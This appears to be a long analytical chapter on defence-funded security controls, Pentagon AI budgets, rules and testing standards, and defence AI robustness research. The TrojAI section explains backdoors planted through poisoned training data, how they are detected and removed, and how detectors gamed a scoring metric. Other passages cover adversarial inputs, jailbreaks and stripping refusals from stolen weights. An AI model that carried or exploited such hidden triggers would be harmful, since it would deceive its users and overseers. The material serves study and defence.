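DES mixes a block of data with a secret key in 16 rounds. In each round, eight tables replace small groups of bits with others. The choice of tables matters because of an attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results. If the tables turn some input differences into particular output differences more often than chance would, the attacker can work out parts of the key.

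Academic researchers published this attack only around 1990, and found that DES resisted it unusually well. They needed about 2<sup>47</sup> chosen messages, or 140 trillion, which made the attack impractical. Landau cites a paper from the early 1990s explaining that IBM and the NSA had known of such attacks by 1975, and that DES's designers had prepared for them. Buyers were therefore protected from an attack they could not have known about. It is less clear who deserves the credit. An internal NSA history credits the agency with helping to strengthen the tables, while IBM's designers described them as their own work.

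They also got a shorter key. An earlier IBM design had used 64 bits, but according to the same NSA history, the two sides "compromised on a 56-bit key". Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so removing eight made an exhaustive search 256 times easier. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build. The search took 56 hours and was somewhat lucky, since the machine had to try only a quarter of the keys. The same search for a 64-bit key would have taken more than a year and a half.

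The two changes suited both of the NSA's jobs, which were to protect American communications and to read foreign ones. Strong tables protected DES against shortcut attacks, while a short key favoured an organisation that could afford an enormous search. This is an inference from the design, since the available records do not show whether the NSA ever searched for DES keys in this way. For most users, DES was still a large improvement on having no public standard, but it did less for people who needed to keep secrets for a long time. Landau points out that health records may need protection for 25 years, so a cipher that stays in use for 15 years has to remain secure for about 40. DES became a standard in 1977 and was publicly broken 21 years later.

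Banks adopted DES widely, and their customers had no setting to change. Banks bore part of the loss when the encryption failed, so they had reason to replace it. Many moved to triple DES, which kept the well-tested tables and made up for the short key by applying the cipher three times.

Later attempts to weaken commercial encryption were easier to see and met more resistance. Under a 1992 agreement, American software companies could get quick approval to export products with 40-bit keys, which a personal computer could break in about a month. Companies disliked selling a weak version abroad and a strong one at home, so the export rules also held back encryption for Americans. In 1993 the government proposed Clipper, an NSA-designed encryption chip for telephones. Government agencies would hold copies of the keys so that police could listen under a court order. The FBI bought 9,000 Clipper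 telephones to create a market. Other customers bought fewer than 8,000, and most of those went to Venezuela and several Middle Eastern countries.

### GPS: one control removed, another withheld

A GPS receiver works out its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a clock error of a third of a microsecond changes a measured distance by about 100 metres. From 1990, under a policy called Selective Availability, the Pentagon made the civilian service less accurate by slightly varying the satellites' clock signals. Only military receivers with the right keys could remove the error. The Pentagon wanted to stop enemies from using GPS to guide weapons.

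The control soon hindered the US military itself. During the Gulf War of 1990–91 it did not have enough military receivers, so many soldiers carried civilian ones, and the Pentagon switched the error off for them. Civilians also learned to cancel the error. A receiver at a known location can measure it and broadcast a correction to others nearby. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, so the government was paying to cancel an error that its own military was introducing.

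President Clinton ended Selective Availability on 1 May 2000. Civilian GPS positions had been accurate to about 100 metres, and errors typically fell to between 10 and 20 metres. The Pentagon said it could still deny the signals to an enemy in a particular region. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not have the feature. The government removed this control deliberately and the public benefited, so keeping a control is not always the safer choice.

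As it had on the ARPANET, the military protected its own GPS users and left the shared service open. It encrypts a separate military signal, so a forger without the key cannot produce a convincing copy. The civilian signal follows a published specification, which allows any manufacturer to build a receiver but also allows anyone with suitable equipment to imitate a satellite. In such an attack, known as spoofing, a transmitter sends false signals slightly stronger than the real ones and gradually leads the receiver to a wrong position.

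Civil aviation has suffered from that choice. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August, mostly near conflict zones. False positions can trigger warnings that an aircraft is about to hit the ground, and crews who see many of these warnings may start to ignore them.

Europe's civilian satellite system, Galileo, now offers a partial remedy, which it declared operational in July 2025:

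1. A satellite sends its navigation data with a message authentication code, made with a key that it has not yet revealed.
2. About half a minute later, it broadcasts the key.
3. The receiver checks that the key is genuine and uses it to verify the earlier data.

A forger learns the key too late to use it, but can still record real signals and rebroadcast them with a delay. The service also does not protect receivers that do not check the codes, so an airline with older equipment is no safer than before.

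### What separates these cases from the failures

| Control | Who paid | Offered to civilians, and on by default? | Used? | Did it hold? | Who is harmed if it is missing or fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux on servers | NSA, Linux companies | Offered; default varies by Linux version | Unevenly | Depends on the policy | Server owners and their customers |
| SELinux on Android | NSA, Google, phone makers | Yes, and compulsory | On all compliant phones | Against known exploits in the developers' tests; weak against kernel flaws | Phone owners |
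| Apple's sandbox | DARPA, US Navy, Apple | Yes on iPhones; on Macs, compulsory only for App Store programs | Widely | Often, but jailbreaks have escaped it | Device owners |
| CHERI | DARPA, British government, Arm | Only in specialised chips | Rarely | Little experience outside research | Device owners |
| DES | IBM, with NSA review | Yes; default in many bank systems | Widely | Tables held; key was too short by 1998 | Banks and their customers |
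| Selective Availability | Pentagon | Imposed on civilians until 2000 | Yes | No, corrections cancelled it | Forces facing an enemy with GPS |
| Encrypted GPS signal | Pentagon | No | By the military | No publicly known forgery | Pilots and ships' crews |

The successful access controls reached users because Google and Apple could decide for everyone, whereas the Orange Book had relied on thousands of separate buyers to ask for them. The two companies had a reason to act, since a phone maker that lets strangers sell programs for its devices will lose customers if those programs steal from users. Google's requirements got manufacturers to adopt the controls, which government purchasing rules had failed to do in the 1980s, and manufacturers could not expect a waiver whenever the rules became inconvenient.

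The controls also changed as they reached billions of people in commercial products. Military systems protected secrets from users without clearance, whereas phones protect one owner from many untrustworthy apps. Engineers kept the idea of a checkpoint that programs cannot override, but gave it rules that suited the new problem. They dropped the requirement that the checkpoint be small enough to test completely, which its inventors thought essential. The Linux and Apple kernels have millions of lines of code, and a flaw in any of them may defeat the control. Phone makers never attempted a formal proof on this scale.

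SELinux's code was published, so outsiders could copy and repair it, but the GPS and ARPANET controls depended on military keys or classified equipment and had to stay with people the government trusted. DES was partly secret. Anyone could use the cipher, but the reasons for its design remained secret for years, so buyers could not tell whether the NSA's involvement had helped or harmed them.

None of these features guarantees that a control will survive, because a control disappears along with the product that contains it, as happened with Multics. *Raising the Bar in Operating System Security* (2009) describes a project, begun in 2008, to bring SELinux's design to Sun's OpenSolaris. That version met a similar end in 2010, when Oracle bought Sun and ended OpenSolaris.

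Looking only at controls that spread also makes it easy to find a common cause after the fact. SELinux and DES are famous because they spread, while a control in a cancelled product may have left almost no record. A fairer test would start with every security project that one agency funded in a given period and trace what happened to each. It would give the secure operating systems that ARPA supported in the late 1970s, none of which reached ordinary customers, as much weight as SELinux's use in Android.

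## What defence money asks of AI researchers: budgets, rules and surveys

Following every AI project that one agency funds would be hard today, because most of the Pentagon's AI money does not pay for research. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that link its commanders, sensors and weapons. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) assigns $2.2 billion of this, less than 4 per cent, to research and development on AI itself. Researchers who take defence money also accept rules about who may work on a project, what they may publish and how they must store their data, and these rules may affect safety practice more than the money does.

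### What the budget buys

The largest item is $46 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned computing. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports that, as part of this plan, the Pentagon wants $29.5 billion for secure data centres, supercomputers and graphics processors. Another $6.8 billion would fit AI into existing weapons and office systems.

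A separate $54 billion heading covers autonomous and remotely operated vehicles, up from the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested under a similar heading a year earlier. Most of the new money would buy equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*, the $53.6 billion drone programme, which overlaps with this heading, includes $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for stopping enemy ones and $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy". Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones* compares two successive years of requests for one small autonomous warfare office. The later figure includes purchases, training and maintenance across the armed services, so the more than 200-fold increase does not measure growth in research.

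Much of this money may never arrive. The AI Arsenal depends on a $350 billion package that the administration wanted to pass through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. By October 2026 the House had instead proposed about $60 billion, largely for munitions and the costs of current conflicts, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). In November the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the full package was "not going to happen", as Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the package into their regular spending bill, but MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists missile defence, drones and munitions as the recipients, not AI computing. Without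 the Arsenal, the AI request falls to $12.5 billion.

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), which lists research spending line by line, shows how little of the growth would reach university researchers:

| Millions of dollars | 2025, actual | 2026, total | 2027, requested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All research, development and testing | 143,346 | 210,385 | 343,689 |
| Basic research | 2,683 | 2,401 | 2,145 |
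| Army grants under University Research Initiatives | 75 | 105 | 63 |
| Three Army research lines named for AI | 52 | 68 | none |
| Office of Operational Test and Evaluation | 349 | 336 | 112 |

The 2027 total includes $125 billion from the doubtful package. The Army may have moved its AI research under other headings, so the missing budget lines do not prove that the work has stopped. The Pentagon says part of the wider cut to science came from moving $1.5 billion away from "underperforming and non-defense-specific research".

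DARPA asked for about $4.4 billion for all subjects in fiscal 2025, equal to about 3 per cent of what the Pentagon spent on research, development and testing that year. Other governments publish few comparable figures. Britain set up a defence innovation body in 2025 with £400 million a year for all kinds of new technology, and the European Defence Fund spends about €1 billion a year across all fields. China announced a total defence budget of 1.78 trillion yuan for 2025 but gave no figure for AI.

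Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in American AI at $109.1 billion in 2024, about 50 times the $2.2 billion that the Pentagon now wants for AI research. The private total excludes what the large technology companies spend on their own data centres. The Pentagon therefore cannot steer the field through grants as ARPA could in the 1960s. It has more influence as a customer, and over university groups with few other sources of funding.

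### The rules depend on the kind of money

President Reagan set the basic rule on openness in 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It says that fundamental research (basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish) should stay unrestricted as far as possible. An agency that needs to keep some of this research secret should classify it. Restrictions set by statute, such as export controls, still apply.

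The Pentagon applies the directive through its budget categories. It normally treats basic research as fundamental wherever it takes place, and applied research as fundamental if a university does it on campus. It usually does not treat prototypes and later development as fundamental. Basic research made up 1.6 per cent of the Pentagon's regular research budget in 2026 and 1.0 per cent of the regular request for 2027. Applied research on campus adds to the fundamental share, but the budget tables do not separate it from other applied research.

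Outside fundamental research, a standard contract clause forbids the contractor to release unclassified information about the work without written approval, which the contractor must request at least ten business days before the planned release. Suppose a doctoral student with a basic research grant discovers that a sticker on a lorry makes an image-recognition model label it a bus. She can publish the finding, but someone who discovers the same flaw while building a prototype under contract must ask an official, who may refuse. If the model is part of a classified system, only people with clearance can learn of the flaw or check the repair.

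Controlled unclassified information, such as technical data about a weapon, falls between open and classified work. The government does not classify it, but a law or policy requires people to protect it. Defence contractors that hold it must meet 110 security requirements published by NIST, such as limiting access to authorised users and logging what those users do. They must also report a cyber incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours.

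For years the Pentagon largely took contractors' word that they complied. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) adds checks at three levels:

1. Contractors with only basic contract information assess themselves each year against 15 requirements.
2. Those with controlled unclassified information must meet all 110. Some may assess themselves, while others need a certificate from an independent assessor.
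3. For the most sensitive programmes, government assessors check 24 further requirements.

The Pentagon began writing Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) requirements into new contracts on 10 November 2025 and planned to require independent certificates more widely a year later. CMMC does not apply to contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products, or to projects that involve neither federal contract information nor controlled unclassified information, which exempts much university research.

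Like the Orange Book, CMMC lets a third party check a security promise, but it rates the contractor's computers rather than the product the contractor sells. The contractor also chooses and pays the independent assessor. Anderson criticised the Common Criteria for the same arrangement.

CMMC protects the government's information, so it covers a company's model weights only if they count as such information, for example because the company trained the model on controlled data. Congress addressed this gap in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it acquires, including model weights, source code and training methods. The requirements must deal with insider threats, poisoned training data, tampering and theft, and can build on CMMC. Section 1512 provides for a department-wide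 policy on attacks specific to AI, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Section 1533 sets up a team to devise a common way of assessing models. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* cites the Senate's successor bill for fiscal 2027, S. 4784.

Since 2023 the Pentagon has also vetted the researchers behind fundamental research proposals for foreign ties, such as membership of a foreign talent programme or undisclosed funding from a rival state. The 2027 budget request includes money for more of these reviews.

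### What the rules strengthen and what they may weaken

| Rule | Strengthens | May weaken |
|---|---|---|
| NSDD-189 | Publication and outside review | Control over findings that help attackers |
| Approval before release | Checks for sensitive details | Prompt disclosure of flaws |
| Classification | Vetting of staff, isolation of computers | Testing by outsiders, reuse of repairs by civilian firms |
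| Controlled information rules and CMMC | Access control, logging, incident reports | Data sharing, bids from small laboratories |
| Reviews of foreign ties | Protection against theft by insiders | Recruitment and collaboration abroad |
| AI sections of the 2026 act | Protection of weights, resistance to tampering | Depends on the requirements the Pentagon writes |

Nearly everything in the middle column concerns security. A company could meet all 110 requirements and still sell a model that outputs a fatal dose when a medic asks how much morphine to give, because the requirements cover access to data, not the model's answers. Defence funding could therefore make a laboratory much better at guarding its model without making the model any safer to use.

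The two aims overlap when it comes to protecting model weights. Someone who steals a model's weights can train its refusals away, just as the owner of an open-weight model can. A laboratory that guards its weights therefore also preserves the safeguards that depend on its hosting the model. The government's requirements could help civilian users if the company protects its commercial models the same way as those it hosts for the Pentagon.

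The effect on outside testing is harder to judge. SELinux benefited from being open, whereas secrecy left doubts about DES. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that civilian and military uses of AI are unusually close, so governments have an incentive to restrict publication, travel and international collaboration even for civilian researchers. The paper also warns that a model that passes its tests may fail in other conditions, as when a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Outside researchers might find such a failure if they could examine the model.

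This position paper's example of a university laboratory that comes under classification rules is hypothetical. NSDD-189 also protects such a laboratory as long as its grant pays for fundamental research. The danger is greater if the laboratory replaces a lost basic research grant with a development contract, and the 2027 request would push it to do so.

### Fewer independent testers at the Pentagon

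The Pentagon's own testers matter more if outsiders cannot examine a military system. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get assessments of new weapons from people outside the service developing them. The services run most of the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes and reports on whether the weapons work in realistic conditions. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

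In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). He wrote in a memo that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Congress still provided $336 million for 2026, but the 2027 request is for $112 million, two-thirds less. The budget tables give no reason. The office received about 23 cents of every $100 in the regular research budget in 2026 and would receive 5 cents in 2027.

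These figures do not measure how much testing is done, since the services have their own test budgets. The Department of War also promises money to evaluate AI tools "in real time" and to test autonomous systems, partly to deliver them faster. But a service that wants a drone by a deadline has a reason to pass it, so service testing is a poor substitute for independent review. The Orange Book centre's reviewers were independent, but they were slow.

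### Two meanings of safety

The standard that testers apply matters as much as the number of testers. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a policy group critical of the AI industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI laboratories of "safety revisionism", or using safety engineering terms with weaker meanings. They fear that officials will hear familiar words and approve systems that fall short of military standards.

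Khlaaf and West begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. In Starr's view, engineers estimate how likely a system is to kill people, and the public, through its representatives, decides how much risk to accept. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West argue that no democratic body has set such a limit for AI, so the companies selling it have set their own.

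Engineers must then show that a system meets the limit by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. A safety case for a train's emergency brake would specify the train's weight, the steepest slope and the weather, then show that the brake fails rarely enough. Khlaaf and West object that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses safety cases to set targets, although a target has to exist before anyone can argue that a system meets it. They also criticise the companies for claiming that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or giving a probability.

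The meaning of "red-teaming" has changed too. In computer security it is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect intruders and respond. AI companies use the word to mean probing a model for harmful answers. Khlaaf and West think this does little to show that a model is fit for, say, picking out targets, since the testers have no specific use in mind. They point out that aviation authorities certify a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no general test for "vehicles".

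Safety integrity levels, which engineers use to rate protective functions, show how demanding the older standards are:

| Level | Failures when the function is needed | Failure-free tests needed, roughly |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 to 10 per cent | 30 |
| 2 | 0.1 to 1 per cent | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 per cent | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001 to 0.01 per cent | 30,000 |

The last column uses the highest failure rate, *p*, that each level allows. A function that fails with probability *p* passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, that probability must be under 0.05, so *n* has to be about 3/*p*.

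Bengio's figures imply a failure rate of roughly 7 per cent per attempt, which would put an AI safeguard in level 1. Judged over ten attempts, it would not qualify for any level. The comparison is rough, because a brake does not face an opponent who studies it to find the conditions in which it fails. But an army does face such an opponent, so this difference hardly helps the case for putting a model with such a safeguard in a weapon.

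MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's safety standard, also sets its strictest rules for software that controls a potentially fatal function on its own. Engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. They can read the code that runs a large AI model, but they cannot read the model's billions of parameters in the same way.

Khlaaf and West think the Pentagon has nevertheless followed the laboratories' lead. It set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for defence, and the task force looked at their broad capabilities. A unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" then replaced it. Khlaaf and West contrast this with a warning from the Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

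A defender of the laboratories can accept all this for a targeting system but reject it for a model with no fixed use. A safety case needs a defined task and setting. When a company releases a chatbot, millions of people choose the tasks, and some want to cause harm. Testing whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent at least identifies a hazard before anyone decides where to use the model. Khlaaf and West partly concede the point, writing that systematic safety methods can improve such evaluations. The numbers in the table are also hard to obtain for a model facing attackers, because passing 30,000 tests is little evidence of how it will handle a new kind of attack.

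This reply works for general release but not for critical military use. If nobody can show that a model meets the threshold for a weapon, the older standards imply that it should not control one, even if there is a good reason why the evidence is missing. Khlaaf and West therefore have good reason to say that a laboratory's general tests cannot replace a safety case for a particular military system.

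Khlaaf and West's account of who is lowering the standard is weaker. They say that laboratories use the fear of an arms race to speed up military adoption, but in 2026 a vendor tried to keep limits on military use and its military customer objected. Military standards also do not always let the public decide which risks are acceptable. Under MIL-STD-882E, a senior acquisition official can accept a high risk. Khlaaf and West report Starr's view that military organisations, like autocracies, tend to put the welfare of the institution above that of the individual. A defence standard may therefore be rigorous about measuring risk and still permit risks that few civilians would accept.

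### What people who build AI have said about defence work

The available surveys of AI professionals are now history, since their authors collected the answers before 2025. They also put different questions to different people:

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences | Do you support or oppose researchers working on various military uses of AI? | Strong opposition to lethal autonomous weapons, much less to logistics |
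| Aiken, Kagan and Page, published 2020 | 160 AI professionals in US industry | How do you feel about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon? | 38 per cent positive, 39 neutral, 24 negative |
| Bowne, published 2023 | Business decision-makers at AI firms | Is the Pentagon an attractive customer? | Yes, despite its contracting process |

The questions in the table are paraphrases. About 17 per cent of the researchers contacted for Zhang and colleagues' *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) took part, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Respondents placed little trust in national militaries. A strong majority also wanted machine learning institutions to review research for possible harm before publication, so many researchers who distrusted the military did not object to publication review itself, and may have cared about who did the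 reviewing and why.

The survey by Aiken, Kagan and Page, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is often useful evidence against the claim that AI workers refuse defence work. But its questions were about Pentagon funding in general, and someone willing to improve the Army's spare-parts forecasts may still refuse to build a weapon. The sample was also small. If it had been random, the margin of error on the 38 per cent figure would be about 8 points either way.

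Bowne surveyed people who decide whether a company bids for contracts, then interviewed some of them. He asked whether they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, whether they were comfortable with lethal uses of their technology, and whether defence work would harm their firm's image. He mainly concluded that slow, rigid contracting put off firms that otherwise found the Pentagon an attractive customer. Bowne was serving in the US military at the time, which may have affected how frankly people answered. His respondents also had sales to gain, unlike an engineer deciding whether to stay on a project.

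None of these surveys measured whether a defence sponsor had changed how the respondents tested or protected their models. A better question would be "In the past year, did a sponsor's rules cause you to delay, drop or add a safety test?" Respondents could remember such an event, and their answers could show an effect in either direction.

### How to show that funding changed safety practice

Counting the papers that thank a defence agency would give only a rough measure of the Pentagon's influence. Most journals and conferences ask authors to name their funders, and the Web of Science, a large index of research papers, has recorded these acknowledgements since 2008. But a count would miss classified work and unpublished work by contractors. It would also treat a project that the Navy designed in detail the same as one in which a Navy fellowship paid a student's rent.

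Even a perfect count would show only a correlation between defence funding and certain habits. Laboratories with locked server rooms and vetted staff find it easier to win defence contracts, so they may have been cautious before they received the money. AI companies also became more secretive in the 2020s for commercial reasons.

A convincing study would compare the same laboratories before and after a change in funding, alongside similar ones whose funding did not change. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 per cent of laboratories in both groups let outsiders test their models in 2026. Two years later the share is 45 per cent among those that gained defence contracts and 55 per cent among the others. The estimated effect of the contracts is

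(45 − 60) − (55 − 60) = −10 percentage points.

The 5-point fall in the second group represents the change that affected everyone. The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which researchers can partly check by comparing the groups' records for several earlier years. They would also have to measure security and safety separately, since a contract might improve the protection of model weights while reducing outside testing.

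The AI lines missing from the Army's budget request could provide such a comparison if Congress follows the request and the work does not reappear elsewhere. Some laboratories would then lose money because of a budget decision rather than their own conduct. That would not hold if the Army had cut weak projects and its safety-minded grantees happened to run the stronger ones.

It is harder to separate the effect of the rules from that of the money, because they come together. One way might be to use the Pentagon's budget category for applied research, which funds both work on campus, which researchers can normally publish, and work elsewhere, which may need approval. Researchers could compare campus and off-campus projects on the same topic, from the same sponsor and of similar size, by how many released their test results and how long they took to do so. They would still have to allow for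 other differences between universities and companies, above all that professors need publications and companies need sales.

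## Defence programmes on AI robustness: results and use by industry

US defence and intelligence agencies have also paid for AI safety and security research directly. The agencies set the problems and tested the solutions, so it is easier to see what the funding produced. DARPA's Explainable AI programme tried to make a model's decisions understandable to its users, and its GARD programme dealt with inputs designed to fool a model. TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, looked for hidden behaviour planted in a model. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, AI systems found and repaired flaws in ordinary software.

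### Explaining a model's decisions

DARPA launched its Explainable AI programme in 2016. *Algorithmic Robustness* describes the programme's goal as models that were easier for people to understand and still performed well. According to *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), DARPA wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems.

The word "appropriately" makes success harder to measure. Suppose an analyst sorts 100 satellite images using a model that gets 80 right. If she accepts every answer, she also gets 80 right. If explanations help her correct 15 of the model's 20 errors, and she keeps its correct answers, she gets 95. But if the explanations are merely persuasive, she may trust the model more and still get 80. Researchers therefore have to record what people do with a model, as well as ask whether they trust it.

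One contractor tested this with a game, as *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes. Participants played a specially built version of StarCraft II, a strategy game, in three stages:

1. They did the whole task themselves.
2. They played with an AI helper that came without explanations.
3. They played with the helper after the contractor's software, CAMEL, had explained its behaviour.

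The researchers recorded how well people played and what they believed about the AI helper's strengths and weaknesses. Players could decide when to use the helper, so those who understood it could give it only the work it did well. The researchers also had to make the task hard enough for the helper to be useful, since otherwise even a perfect explanation could not have raised anyone's score. Players improve with practice, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the explanations. Researchers need to compare players who received explanations with players who had the same practice but no explanations.

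The contractor found it difficult to explain a very technical system to users who were not developers. A more basic problem is that most explanation methods are "post-hoc", meaning they produce an explanation after the model has made its decision. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* notes that it is often difficult to make a model transparent with these methods. An explanation can sound sensible without describing what the model computed.

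The programme also produced guidance on testing. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the programme, has a chapter on evaluating explanations with human participants. Commercial use of such work is hard to trace because engineers can use a published method in a product without mentioning who paid for the research.

### Inputs that fool a model

GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) dealt with attacks such as a sticker that makes an image-recognition model label a lorry as a bus. Some attacks need no visible sticker, because many tiny changes to an image can together have the same effect.

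A very simple model shows why. Suppose it calculates a "lorry" score by multiplying the brightness of each pixel, *x*<sub>i</sub>, by a weight, *w*<sub>i</sub>, and adding up the results. An attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. He darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens those with negative weights, so the score falls by

ε × (|*w*<sub>1</sub>| + |*w*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*w*<sub>n</sub>|).

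If the image has 10,000 pixels, the weights average 0.01 in size and each pixel changes by ε = 1 per cent of full brightness, the score falls by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1. That may be enough to change the label, although nobody would notice the difference in any one pixel. Neural networks are more complicated, but an attacker with access to the model can still calculate which way to change each pixel.

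A defence that stops one attack may fail against an attacker who knows how it works, so developers need to test it against many attacks. GARD produced tools for this testing. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) lists a virtual testbed, a toolbox and a benchmark dataset. The testbed is called Armory. The toolbox, called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, is a library of attacks and defences that developers can run on their own models.

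Publishing these tools made them available to companies, but that is weak evidence that companies used them. Download counts are also weak evidence, because automated systems may download the same package many times and students may try it once for a course. Much better evidence would be a report on a model in which the company named the attacks it had run and gave the failure rates. Even then, the tools would mainly provide assurance, since a company could measure a weakness with them and release the model anyway.

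### Hidden triggers and how TrojAI tested for them

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 and started it the following year. In this programme, a trojan is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI system that detects network intruders. An attacker who poisons its training data can train it to ignore any traffic that carries a secret mark. The system passes ordinary tests because none of the test data contains the mark.

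The programme assumed that a buyer receives a finished model and cannot inspect how the supplier trained it. The Pentagon was in a similar position when Honeywell unknowingly shipped it a copy of Multics containing Karger and Schell's trap door.

NIST and the other test teams built 19,264 models for the programme and put trojans in about half of them. A typical detection round had four steps:

1. NIST published some of the models and identified which were clean.
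2. Research teams used these to build a detector, which they submitted as a self-contained program.
3. NIST ran the program, without internet access, on models it had kept secret.
4. The detector gave each model a probability of containing a trojan, and NIST posted the results on a public leaderboard.

Later rounds published fewer models, in some cases one clean and one trojaned, because a real buyer would have few examples to learn from.

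The original score was cross-entropy, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always answers 50 per cent scores 0.69. Early rounds set a target of 0.345, which a detector could reach by giving the correct answer a probability of about 71 per cent every time. Confident mistakes were penalised severely, so a detector that gave the correct answer for a model a probability of 1 per cent scored 4.6 on that model. Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores even though their detectors found no more trojans.

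The programme therefore changed its main measure to the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### Finding trojans and removing them

The teams settled on two main ways to detect trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is quick but works best on small models and when known clean models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that reliably forces the model to give a particular answer. If an unusually small change is enough, it may be a planted trigger. This method takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful of the two, especially as models grew.

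Both methods produced false alarms. A clean model may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and a detector may flag this shortcut as sabotage. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and note that attackers may be able to exploit them too. Such a false alarm may therefore still reveal a real fault.

Detectors also tended to work best in the round they were built for. In the image-recognition rounds of 2020 and 2021, several did well on their own round's models but poorly on those from other rounds. Adapting detectors from images to text took substantial extra work. A buyer with an unfamiliar type of model therefore could not assume that the winning detector would work on it.

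The language-model results overstate how well the detectors work. In a round that began in April 2024, the best detectors from four teams had a perfect AUC of 1, but the test set contained only 12 models. The testers had made their large language models by altering existing ones, which makes detection easier because a detector can look for changes from the original. Each planted trigger also worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

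The testers later tried these four detectors on models with less reliable triggers. Results varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did no better than guessing. But in a round with smaller question-answering models, less reliable triggers reduced the AUC by less than 0.05 in the median case. An attacker may not need a reliable trigger, because one that inserts a security flaw one time in five could do a lot of damage in a coding assistant with thousands of users.

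From 2022 the programme also worked on removing trojans, which is attractive when a model is too expensive to throw away. It measured success by a score called Fidelity:

Fidelity = [(*A*<sub>before</sub> − *A*<sub>after</sub>) / *A*<sub>before</sub>] × (*U*<sub>after</sub> / *U*<sub>before</sub>)

Here *A* is how often the trigger works and *U* is how well the model performs its normal task. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100 to 20 per cent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, Fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second factor is necessary because a repair can easily remove a trojan by ruining the model.

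This was difficult with large language models. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best of seven entries had a Fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked 66 per cent of the time after its repairs. Even that score overstates its performance, because a clean model automatically gets full marks for the first factor. NIST's example entry, which it provided to show teams how to package their software, scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved and that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

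There is little sign of commercial use. The final report's section on commercial and governmental impact discusses the risks of trojans but names no company or agency that uses TrojAI's detectors. Reese and colleagues say the programme's published models have become a standard benchmark in AI safety research, though they admit they had hoped to involve outside researchers more than they did.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

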